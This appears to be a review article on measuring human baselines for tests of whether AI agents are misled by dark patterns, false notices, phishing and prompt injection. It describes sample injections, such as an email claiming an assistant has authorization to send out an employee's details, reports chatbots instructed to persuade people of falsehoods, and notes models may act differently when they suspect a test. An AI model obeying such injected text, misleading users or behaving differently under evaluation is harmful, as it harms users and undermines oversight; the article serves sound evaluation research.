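# Human Baselines in Tests of Whether AI Systems Are Misled

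## What a human baseline is, and what counts as misleading information

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a test that researchers also give to an AI model. A model that scores 70% is below the baseline if people get 95% on the same questions, but above it if they get 60%. Researchers have long reported human baselines for exams, puzzles and questions about images. They now also report them for tests of deception, in which someone plants a false notice, a distorted chart or a deceptive web page among the materials to see whether the model is misled.

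Deception matters more when the AI system being deceived can act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for instance on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent that accepts a false invoice as genuine may pay it, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

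Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a kettle for less than $40. The agent finds one for $32 and goes to the checkout, where the box for a $9 warranty is already ticked. Nothing on the page is false, the warranty's price is shown beside the box, and one click would clear it. If the agent simply pays, the user gets a warranty they didn't ask for and goes a dollar over budget. Real shops do this. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) give the preselected protection plan as an example of a design that is easy to miss. They planted preselected options and eight other types of manipulative design on 55 live websites to test agents and people.

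Suppose that 40 of 100 human shoppers buy a warranty at a checkout where its box is already ticked. Some of them may have wanted the warranty or clicked carelessly, so a researcher needs a clean control to measure the effect of the tick. A clean control is the same task with the misleading element removed, which in this case means the same page with the box empty. If 4 shoppers in 100 tick the empty box themselves, the ready-made tick accounts for the other 36. That difference is susceptibility, or how much more often someone errs with misleading material than with a clean version of it. Suppose an agent also buys the warranty 40 times in 100 when the box is already ticked, but 30 times in 100 when it starts out empty. Its error rate with the ticked box equals the shoppers', but its susceptibility is 10 points compared with their 36, because most of its errors come from general clumsiness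 at checkouts.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 web tasks in two versions, one with a deceptive design and one without. On the clean versions, neither people nor agents ever ended up with the outcome that the deceptive design promoted. For some tasks this result must be close to automatic, because nobody can buy an add-on that the page no longer offers. Keeping the add-on's box on the page but leaving it empty is a stricter control. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021) used the same arrangement with people alone. Participants had to buy a hoodie from a web shop, and about a third got a clean version while the rest got a deceptive one.

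### Four kinds of misleading material

Misleading information is content that tends to produce a false belief or an unwanted action, even if every statement in it is true. A narrower definition would exclude the warranty box.

The plainest case is a false statement, such as the line "By law, this kettle must be sold with a warranty" at the checkout. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices about payments, login details and changed schedules, and gave models simulated tools to act on them. They paired each notice with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. A model that ignored every notice would therefore look safe on the false ones but fail on all the legitimate ones.

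True statements can also suggest something false. The shop might print "Four in five customers protect their kettle", which could be true, but only because the box is ticked by default. Deceiving people with true statements is called paltering, a term that *When intents to educate can misinform* traces through negotiation, politics and sales. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of someone selling a car that has often broken down. Asked about mechanical problems in the past year, the seller replies that the car drives very smoothly and handles well.

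Models can be misled this way too. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, multiple-choice questions such as which country Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but most of the models chose Germany when the question included a true sentence about his second wife, who was German. Across 1,000 questions, hints of this kind cut accuracy by 25% on average. Those models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, but the problem persists. In November 2026, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues) arranged truthful fragments about news events into social media feeds that hinted at a rumour without stating it. One feed about the siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13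 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted such rumours more than 65% of the time.

A test limited to falsehoods would miss much of what misleads people. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* estimates that posts that encouraged doubt about vaccines but were not flagged by fact-checkers lowered Americans' intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. A flagged post had a larger effect on each person who saw it, but few people saw one, whereas stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on the site.

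The ticked box is a deceptive interface, or dark pattern, which is an interface designed to steer users into choices they did not intend. Guo and colleagues call this type preselection, while Cuvin and colleagues classify it as "sneaking", along with hidden fees and items in the basket that the user did not add. The box misleads through its default setting, even though nothing on the page is false. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) discusses legislation that covers pre-ticked boxes even when they are transparent and the buyer has thought about the agreement, on the admittedly controversial assumption that such boxes generally bypass reflection.

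Prompt injection means placing instructions in outside content to make an AI system do what its user did not ask for. In the kettle shop, it could be a line in the product description telling AI assistants that they must keep the warranty for the order to go through. A human shopper would find the line odd and move on, so the human equivalent is harder to identify than it is for a ticked box. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) suggests one. Early injections were bare commands, but the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through pretexts and false authority. One email from 2025 posed as a friendly follow-up about restructuring materials and assured the recipient's "assistant tool" that it had full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. It worked in half of the trials with one user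 request. OpenAI compares an agent in this position to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to deceive. This worker is a human counterpart to the agent, though a trained employee at work is quite different from someone buying a kettle. The email also combines two kinds of misleading information, since the authorization it claimed was false.

### What a human score is for

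Researchers collect human scores to show that a task can be done, to show how hard it is, or to judge whether a model's failure is acceptable. They can use the same percentage for all three purposes, and much confusion comes from taking a score reported for one purpose and using it for another.

A few people are enough to show that a task can be done, but not to show how well ordinary people do on it. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small game-like puzzles for testing AI reasoning, the designers tried each environment on ten members of the public and kept it only if it passed an "easy for humans" bar. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, 98.8% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one participant within three attempts, but the average success rate was 64.2%. Someone could call a model that scored between these figures "below human level" or "above"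 it by choosing which one to use as the baseline.

To measure a task's difficulty, a researcher needs to know how people typically perform on it. The evaluation organisation METR records how long people take to complete software tasks and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. However, difficulty for a model may not rise in proportion to difficulty for people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems.

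*DECEPTICON* contains both sorts of human evidence. Human checkers tested whether the deceptive design in each generated task worked and whether the task was still solvable, and these checks removed almost 70% of the candidates. Separately, Cuvin and colleagues recruited 200 people who did not know about the deceptive designs, as a baseline for difficulty, and the designs steered them in 31% of the generated tasks. Only the second group's results would be reported as the human score. In other benchmarks, readers often cannot tell which sort of person produced that score.

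Judging an agent's failure requires more than the agent's score. When an agent leaves a preselected warranty in the basket, its maker may argue that shoppers do the same. The argument has some force, because people in the *SusBench* study avoided preselected options only 44.1% of the time, but whether that excuses the agent is disputed. Making the argument at all requires a figure for how often comparable people make the same error in comparable circumstances.

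A score collected to show that the task can be done does not supply that figure. Suppose the designers of the kettle test ask five colleagues to try the checkout, and all five clear the box, for a human score of 100%. The colleagues knew that the page held a trick and were in no hurry, and if they had failed, the designers would probably have changed the page or thrown it out. Their score establishes only that the box can be cleared. An agent that fails 40 times in 100 looks far worse than people by comparison, but ordinary shoppers might fail just as often.

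Something similar has happened with tests of image understanding. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks under controlled viewing conditions. On V\*, a benchmark of fine detail in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Participants in *HumanVQA* scored 60.6%, even though they saw the question first, had unlimited time and chose between only two answers. The images were shown at a fixed size, so some targets may have been too small to make out, and both figures could be correct. According to Kang and colleagues, the original scores were meant only to show that the tasks were solvable. Viewing conditions also affected how many models beat people. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 6 beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they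 wanted.

Most papers do not describe their human tests well enough for a careful reader to allow for all this. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this type and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's.

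### Which human

One condition of a deception test is what the participant knows beforehand. An uninformed participant does the task without being told that deception may occur. Guo and colleagues described their study to participants as a simulated online shopping experiment, and 25 of the 29 thought the planted designs were the websites' own. A warned participant knows in advance that some of the material may be deceptive. An expert participant has training in the subject or in spotting the kind of deception under test, and someone can have one kind of training without the other. An appliance engineer, for example, may know that the warranty is poor value but miss the ticked box that a former designer of checkout pages would look for first.

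Prior information changes models' results too. When Kanaan and colleagues added a short warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 7% of the false notices instead of 29%, but it handled only 48% of the genuine ones correctly, down from 89%. A question can also work as a warning. Their standard procedure asked each model to rate a notice's credibility before acting on it, and when they dropped that step, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points across five models.

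The claim that "a human would err too" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human and under what conditions. In the warranty example, it may be true of an uninformed shopper in a hurry but false of the same shopper after a warning, and it is very probably false of the former checkout designer. The claim also needs to specify what the agent was told. If the agent's developer has written "watch for pre-ticked boxes" into its instructions, the agent is in the position of a warned shopper, and comparing it with uninformed shoppers makes its performance look better than it is.

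## How people respond to false and misleading information

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and that until then they don't think to doubt it. A shopper who pays for a pre-ticked warranty, for example, may never have considered whether the page was honest. Levine considers believing by default sensible because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to the occasional liar. The idea goes back to an experiment he and Steven McCornack published in 1990, in which even participants who had been made highly suspicious leaned towards belief.

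Asking research participants "Is this person telling the truth?" makes them suspicious in a way people usually aren't in ordinary life. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary from the standpoint of truth-default theory, argues that without such a prompt people's accuracy at detecting lies in real time "approaches zero". If that is right, most published figures on lie detection describe warned participants, and unwarned ones would do far worse.

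### Detecting lies

The standard figure for how well people detect lies when they know to look for them comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 people. In a typical study, about 40 people without training or equipment each judged whether strangers were lying in 16 messages of just under a minute, and usually half of the messages were lies. Across the studies, people judged 54% of messages correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards belief even though their task was to look for deception.

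Accuracy varied little between studies. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated its standard deviation at 4.5 percentage points. The share of messages that people accepted as true varied nearly twice as much, and in studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to reject more of the truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were. Picking a study with suspicious judges could therefore give a high human score on lies, even though those judges might be no better at telling lies from truths.

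Overall accuracy also depends on how many of the messages are lies. To predict it, Levine multiplies people's accuracy on truths by the share of messages that are true, does the same for lies, and adds the two. With Bond and DePaulo's averages, people would get about 60% right if one message in ten were a lie, but 49% if nine in ten were. This assumes that people are equally suspicious in both cases, which they might not be if nearly everyone were lying to them.

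Most of these judges had little to go on besides a stranger's words and manner. Levine doubts that manner reveals much, and other information can help much more. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) devised an incentive that predicted when speakers would lie. Judges who saw the speaker and knew about the incentive distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly. This is an extreme case because the researchers designed the incentive to be revealing, but people often do know what the other side stands to gain. A shopper, for example, can work out why a seller has already ticked the warranty box.

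### Repetition, correction and memory

The illusory truth effect is the tendency for statements to seem truer when people have met them before. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and Payne found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better. Psychologists had long assumed that knowledge would prevent the effect. The study estimated what participants knew from norms for each fact and from a knowledge test they took afterwards. One of the false statements, quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, was that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots.

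The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Fazio and colleagues found that participants sometimes relied on this feeling even when they had the right answer in memory, which the researchers call knowledge neglect. A higher truth rating isn't the same as belief. Someone who moves from rating a statement "certainly false" to "probably false" adds to the effect, but still thinks the statement is false and would not act on it. The effect is therefore evidence that repetition pushes people towards error, but it doesn't tell us much about how often they act on false information.

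There is firmer evidence that people later repeat errors they have encountered. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, the researchers asked participants general-knowledge questions and two weeks later gave them stories containing mistakes, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants repeated mistakes from the stories on questions they had previously answered correctly, including ones they had answered with the highest level of confidence. Knowing the correct fact beforehand did not make them less likely to repeat a mistake.

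False suggestions can also change what people report having seen. Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed this in 1978 with slides of a red Datsun at a junction. Some participants saw a stop sign and others a yield sign. They then answered a question that mentioned either the sign they had seen or the other one. When later asked which of two slides they had seen, 75% of those given the accurate question chose correctly, compared with 41% of those given the misleading one. Part of this gap may exist because the accurate question reminded people of the right sign. A question that mentioned neither sign would have been a better control.

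Correcting a falsehood does not always remove its influence. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, for instance to explain the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction came with another cause for the fire, such as arson. A 2022 review by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues describes two explanations. Readers may fail to work the correction into their understanding of the event, or they may recall the false detail without the correction. Asking people whether they noticed a correction is therefore a poor test of whether they still rely on the false detail.

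### Telling true news from false

People tell true from false considerably better in studies of news than in studies of lying. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found to be false. On average, participants rated the true headlines 1.12 standard deviations higher than the false ones, compared with a gap of about 0.4 between truths and lies in Bond and DePaulo's studies. Among participants with individual-level data, 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news.

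Researchers suggest that news offers better clues to the truth than a speaker's behaviour does. False stories tend to be more sensational and more politically slanted, and the outlets people trust least publish more of them. Taking headlines from fact-checking sites probably helped too, since someone had already thought those stories worth checking. Three of the papers instead used headlines collected automatically from news outlets as they appeared, and people in those studies were worse at telling true from false.

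Pfänder and Altay also found that people rated true headlines less accurately than false ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. This suggests that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news, whereas in studies of lying they lean towards belief. Pfänder and Altay point out that true news is far more common than false news, so excessive doubt could distort people's beliefs more than excessive trust.

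The second finding, that people lean towards doubt, is less secure than the first. In the three papers with freshly collected headlines, people instead believed too much. The lean towards doubt also varied with the answer scale, from about half a standard deviation in studies with a four-point scale to roughly zero in those with a seven-point scale. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 individual judgements from 31 experiments in the United States and found no overall lean. Participants were right about 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones. Individual experiments leaned in either direction, so a researcher who ran only one could have reported that people were gullible or that they were cynical.

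People's judgments of headlines also don't show how they behave with them. Sultan and colleagues found that older adults were better than younger ones at telling true news from false, yet earlier research indicates that older adults share more misinformation. People scrolling through a feed don't normally ask themselves whether each item is true. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that asking participants to rate accuracy may itself have made them more discerning.

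### Inattention or partisanship

Most people can tell true news from false when asked to, and researchers disagree about why they still sometimes fall for false news. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand are the best-known defenders of the view that people don't stop to think. A rival explanation is partisanship, meaning that people accept what suits their side, and the cleverer they are, the better they can justify it. Careful thinkers should be harder to mislead if the problem is inattention, but more biased if it is partisanship.

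Many of the participants studied by Sultan and colleagues had taken a short test of analytical thinking, built from questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Those with higher scores were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, as the inattention account predicts. People were also more likely to call a headline true if it suited their own side, whether or not it was true, but political agreement made no clear difference to how well they told true from false. This bias was stronger among people with higher test scores, as the partisan account predicts. So analytical thinking seems mainly to improve discernment, while partisanship shifts response bias. A study that reports only how many false headlines people believed cannot separate these two effects.

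Pfänder and Altay found a similar pattern for politics, except that people were sceptical of news that favoured the other side without being clearly credulous towards news that favoured their own. A preference for one's own side may also come from trust in its sources rather than wishful thinking. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that conservatives and liberals each rate misinformation as more accurate when it comes from their own side's sources, because they consider those sources more credible. Someone who trusts a newspaper because it has seemed reliable for years may believe a false story in it without wanting it to be true.

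The psychologist Hugo Mercier goes further, arguing in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He builds on work he published in 2010 with Dan Sperber and colleagues on "epistemic vigilance", the capacities people use to guard against misinformation from others. People check new claims against what they already believe, consider who is speaking and whether that person has reason to mislead them, and respond to the quality of the arguments. Levine would agree that trusting others usually serves people well, but he thinks people mostly don't check claims until something prompts them to, while Sperber and colleagues think people are always doing some checking.

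People's doubts about true news fit Mercier's view, and so does the near-perfect performance of the judges who knew the speaker's incentive. The witnesses who saw the Datsun's journey and were misled fit it less well, though they had no obvious reason to suspect the person asking the questions.

### Wrong advice from AI

If people respond to the quality of arguments, someone arguing for the truth should have an advantage, because there is more good evidence to offer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first study, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with its safeguards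 removed. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it. GPT-4o with its safeguards was about equally persuasive.

The chatbot was more persuasive in some respects when it argued for the truth. Its arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while its arguments for a theory moved only 7% that far. Arguments against a theory also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for one had little. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, its arguments for the theories raised belief by less than 5 points. So participants were misled in good part because the chatbot was free to invent evidence, which they had little means of checking in a short conversation.

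Afterwards, participants learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first study, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This result looks more hopeful than that of the warehouse fire experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. Costello and colleagues measured how strongly people believed the theory straight after a detailed rebuttal, while Johnson and Seifert tested whether people still used a corrected detail when reasoning about something else.

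Those participants met their misleading chatbot only once. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined whether people learn to distrust an AI adviser that keeps giving them bad advice. In the first three of their four experiments, psychology students answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. The students' instructions included a mild warning that the adviser "may not always be correct".

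In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Half of the students had seen the correct answer after each earlier discussion. Among these, 67% gave in to an adviser that had been right four times, but only 21% to one that had been wrong four times. Among students who hadn't seen the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust starts high and falls only when they have evidence of mistakes.

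Even students who had that evidence were unsure how to interpret it. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser rated it as frequently incorrect, but thought it about as likely to be making honest errors as following instructions to mislead them. That distinction matters with a fraudulent email or a rigged shop page, because someone who attributes a mistake to carelessness may go on trusting the rest.

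In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, using 386 adults recruited online and GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer in 83% of discussions and with the human adviser's in 65%. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The AI's figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results therefore support Mercier's optimism most when people argue with people, although the experiment was too small to show that the truth helped human advisers more than it helped the AI. All of the AI rates are also specific to the models tested, and newer models may argue better or may decline to mislead at all, as GPT-5.2 almost always did when Costello and colleagues asked it to promote conspiracy theories.

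### Four human rates from one task

Across Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, the share of students who gave in to an always-wrong adviser at the end of a conversation ranged from 21% to 89%. Most of the difference came from how sure the students were of their own answer to the last question and whether they had seen the correct answers during the conversation.

| Student's confidence on the last question | Feedback on earlier questions | Took the adviser's answer | Expected to switch by chance | Difference |
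|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 61% | 40% | 21 points |
| Low | No | 89% | 39% | 50 points |
| High | Yes | 21% | 3% | 18 points |
| High | No | 48% | 3% | 45 points |

The chance column follows Jones and colleagues' assumption that a student who is certain of an answer never changes it unprompted, while one with no idea changes it half the time. It stands in for a clean control, in which students would have answered again without advice. The groups were small, with 35 to 61 students each. In the two low-confidence rows, the adviser was right on the last question for about half of the students, so those figures are rates of giving in rather than error rates.

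Unsure students switched answers far more often than confident ones, but most of that gap disappears after subtracting the switches that would probably have happened anyway. The remaining effect of the misleading advice depended mainly on feedback. It was about 20 percentage points for students who had feedback and nearly 50 for those who did not. The form of the advice also mattered. When the adviser gave a one-line answer with no discussion, 6% of the confident students with feedback gave in.

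Someone defending an AI model that accepts false advice half the time could cite the 89% to call it more careful than people, while a critic could cite the 6% to call it less careful. Both figures come from psychology students answering questions from the same list of 30. General figures, such as 54% for lies or 68% for headlines, are even less suitable as the human rate on a test with, say, false invoices. That test needs people who handle invoices, and its designers must decide how soon those people find out about their mistakes. A clerk who pays a false invoice and learns of it the same afternoon is much like the students who saw the correct answers, but one whose firm never notices will probably go on trusting the sender.

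## Choosing which people to compare a model with

A firm that lets an AI agent handle its incoming email, including invoices, may want to know how well its own staff would have handled the same messages. It could test people under at least five conditions, each of which would give a different human baseline.

| Participants | What they know or have | What their score measures | Deployed system it suits |
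|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Only the task, such as "deal with this inbox" | How often deception works in ordinary use | An assistant with no instructions about deception |
| Warned in general | Some messages may be deceptive | How well people do when they are alert | An agent with a general instruction to be careful |
| Told the specific trick | The signs to look for | Whether people can apply a known rule | An agent with a rule for that kind of deception |
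| Given means to check | A phone, a supplier list or a search engine | Whether people check, and whether checking helps | An agent with tools for verifying claims |
| Expert | Training in the subject or the deception | How well a trained person can do the task | A system that replaces a specialist, such as a fraud analyst |

These conditions can overlap. An accounts clerk usually has a phone and a list of suppliers, but nobody has told them that today's email contains a fraud. A clerk who can check but hasn't been warned is therefore the natural comparison for an agent with the same tools and no special instructions. Comparing the agent with fraud analysts would instead show how much safer the firm would be if it paid a specialist to read everything.

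### What a warning does

Most of the evidence on the effect of what participants know comes from research on phishing, in which a message poses as a legitimate one to get the recipient to open a link, give away a password or send money. Parsons and colleagues (2013), in *Phishing for the Truth*, asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role play, and told only half of them that the study was about spotting phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They were better at telling phishing from genuine emails, with no shift in response bias, the overall tendency to call an email phishing.

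*The design of phishing studies*, a later article on the same experiment, warns against generalising from studies that explicitly ask people to identify phishing. A human score from such a quiz is probably too high a standard for an agent told only to process the mail.

Even a one-line warning can help people a little in spotting false answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans answers that GPT-3.5 had written to general questions. Each participant saw six correct answers, six with subtle fabrications and six with obvious ones. About half of the participants also saw a line under each answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information. Those who saw the warning rated both kinds of false answer as slightly less accurate than the other participants did, while their ratings of the correct answers did not differ significantly. The warning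 had no clear effect on which answers people chose to share. Warnings about news have had mixed results, and Nahar and colleagues mention one study in which such warnings reduced trust in authentic stories.

Models often respond to a warning by rejecting more of everything, as Gemini-3.6-Flash did with the genuine notices in *Beyond Belief*. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested eleven models, mostly from 2025, on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails under ten different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model. One prompt described a security-focused assistant that should err on the side of caution, and another described an executive assistant with a busy boss who should not waste time on excessive verification. With the cautious prompt, the models let through an average of 7% of the phishing emails and blocked 57% of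 the legitimate ones. With the hurried prompt, they let through 55% of the phishing emails and blocked 26% of the legitimate ones.

A warned agent and a warned person could therefore miss the same share of phishing emails but reject very different amounts of real mail. The table above also has no row for the hurried prompt. Its human equivalent is an employee whose boss has told them to stop double-checking things, so a researcher who wants a baseline would have to give participants the same instruction.

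### Specific signs and workplace training

Some studies teach people the signs of phishing just before testing them. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, gave participants a short training module and then asked them to classify emails from a fictitious company. Each legitimate email was paired with a phishing email on the same theme, such as a payroll adjustment. Some of the legitimate emails had suspicious features, such as links or deadlines, because real office email has them too. Since all the participants took the training, their scores don't show how much it helped.

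A rule that is too specific can make models miss more phishing emails of some kinds. One of Litvak's prompts told models to check whether the sender's address and the link belonged to the same website. With this rule, they caught 84.6% of ordinary phishing emails but only 43.1% of a small group in which the address and link matched. With a plain prompt without the rule, they caught 81.2% of that group. People might also rely too heavily on such a rule. To find out, a researcher would have to give participants the same rule as the model and include phishing emails that satisfy it.

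Workplace training is a much looser kind of information than a rule taught minutes before a test. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2015 experiment in which 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry were sent a simulated phishing email without knowing they were in an experiment. In the control group, about a third clicked on the link and 22% gave away their password. Three emails about phishing, the last sent twelve days before the test, lowered the share who gave their password by 6 percentage points. An earlier simulated attack, which the ministry explained to staff the same day, lowered it by 8 points, and combining the two did not do substantially better. The control group had also received some information, since an intranet notice had told all staff that the ministry would never ask for their passwords.

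A larger trial found a weaker effect. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked saw training material or, in the control group, an error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and how recently someone had taken the annual security course made no detectable difference. The choice of email mattered far more. Some drew clicks from 1% or 2% of recipients and others from 30%. One reason for the weak effect is that people hardly looked at the material, with more than half of the training sessions ending within ten seconds.

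Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 14,000 company employees in which those who received training failed more often than those who did not. In a follow-up with 4,554 employees, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing again. Ho and colleagues take this to mean that training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat.

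If the effect of phishing training fades within months, "trained staff" is a poor description of a comparison group. An employee who took a course in March is probably closer to an uninformed participant by autumn. An employee who was reminded about phishing on the morning of the test is a warned participant, whatever courses they have taken. A paper that reports a human baseline from employees should state when they last heard about phishing and what they were told.

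Being fooled once doesn't reliably make people more careful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. But after allowing for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the educational page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Jones and colleagues' students, by contrast, learned from feedback to distrust an adviser that kept misleading them. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. The students also dealt with the same adviser each time, whereas each campaign used a different email.

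### Means to check, and experts

A way to check a story only protects people who use it. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, gave agents control of simulated apps, including ones for payments, messages and shopping, while another model posed as someone the user would trust and tried to obtain money or private information. In half of the 320 tasks, the agent could contact people who would truthfully deny the story. In a quarter, it had no way to check, and in the rest, accomplices confirmed the lie. Every model checked fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked.

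A safety prompt cut GPT-5.4's failure rate on the Chinese-language tasks from 18.1% to 0.6%, but raised its rate of checking only from 9.5% to 15.8%. The prompt mostly made the agent more likely to refuse, which helps against fraud but might harm a user whose relative really needs money for an operation.

Checking can also come too late to help. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed pages promoting invented brands among 72,039 real web pages and asked ten agents for shopping recommendations. Agents with cautious instructions looked for independent evidence more often than those with standard ones, but checking rarely led an agent to drop an invented brand it had already accepted. A human group for either test would need the same contacts or search engine, and the researchers would need to record how often participants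 used them and whether they were misled.

Experts can be hard to identify. In Parsons and colleagues' experiment, participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall than the others. The training may have made them overconfident, but a computing qualification is also not training in spotting phishing. Suitable experts for He and colleagues' tasks would be people like the anti-fraud specialists who advised on the design. If a few such specialists took the test without having seen the tasks, their results would show how well a trained person can do.

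### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested is roughly comparable to a participant who knows the purpose of a study. But researchers decide what participants know, while a model may work out from the materials that it is being tested. For instance, *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) required phishing emails to use fictional organisations and placeholder secrets. This is a sensible precaution, but a model could take either as a sign that nothing in the inbox is real.

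Suspecting a test may not affect a model in the same way as it affects people. Parsons and colleagues' informed participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they knew what to be careful about. A model may suspect a test without knowing what is being tested. It might then become more careful in general, and its score would overstate how well it would do in use. Or it might conclude that no real money is at stake and follow the link, and its score would understate how well it would do. Participants in a role play can reason in the same way, since they know that the invoices aren't theirs to pay.

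Researchers could use Parsons and colleagues' design and tell the model in half of the runs that it is taking a phishing test. If this changes its behaviour a great deal, the other runs are probably closer to ordinary use, and people who were not told about the test are a reasonable comparison for them. If it changes little, the model may be equally careful in both conditions, or it may have guessed that it was being tested without being told, in which case it should be compared with people who were told. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish these possibilities when it mentions a test, but a model can suspect a test without writing so.

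### Recruiting, paying and deceiving participants

Many studies recruit people through online platforms that pay a fixed fee per task, which rewards speed. Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021), in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, recruited 600 people on two such platforms for a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes, paid $2.40 and included 14 emails to classify. They counted participants as dishonest if they finished in under three minutes or gave a meaningless answer to an open question. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 40.7% were dishonest, compared with 4.3% on Prolific. Many of the dishonest participants on Mechanical Turk answered that every email was phishing. Including them would make people look better at catching phishing and worse at recognising real email.

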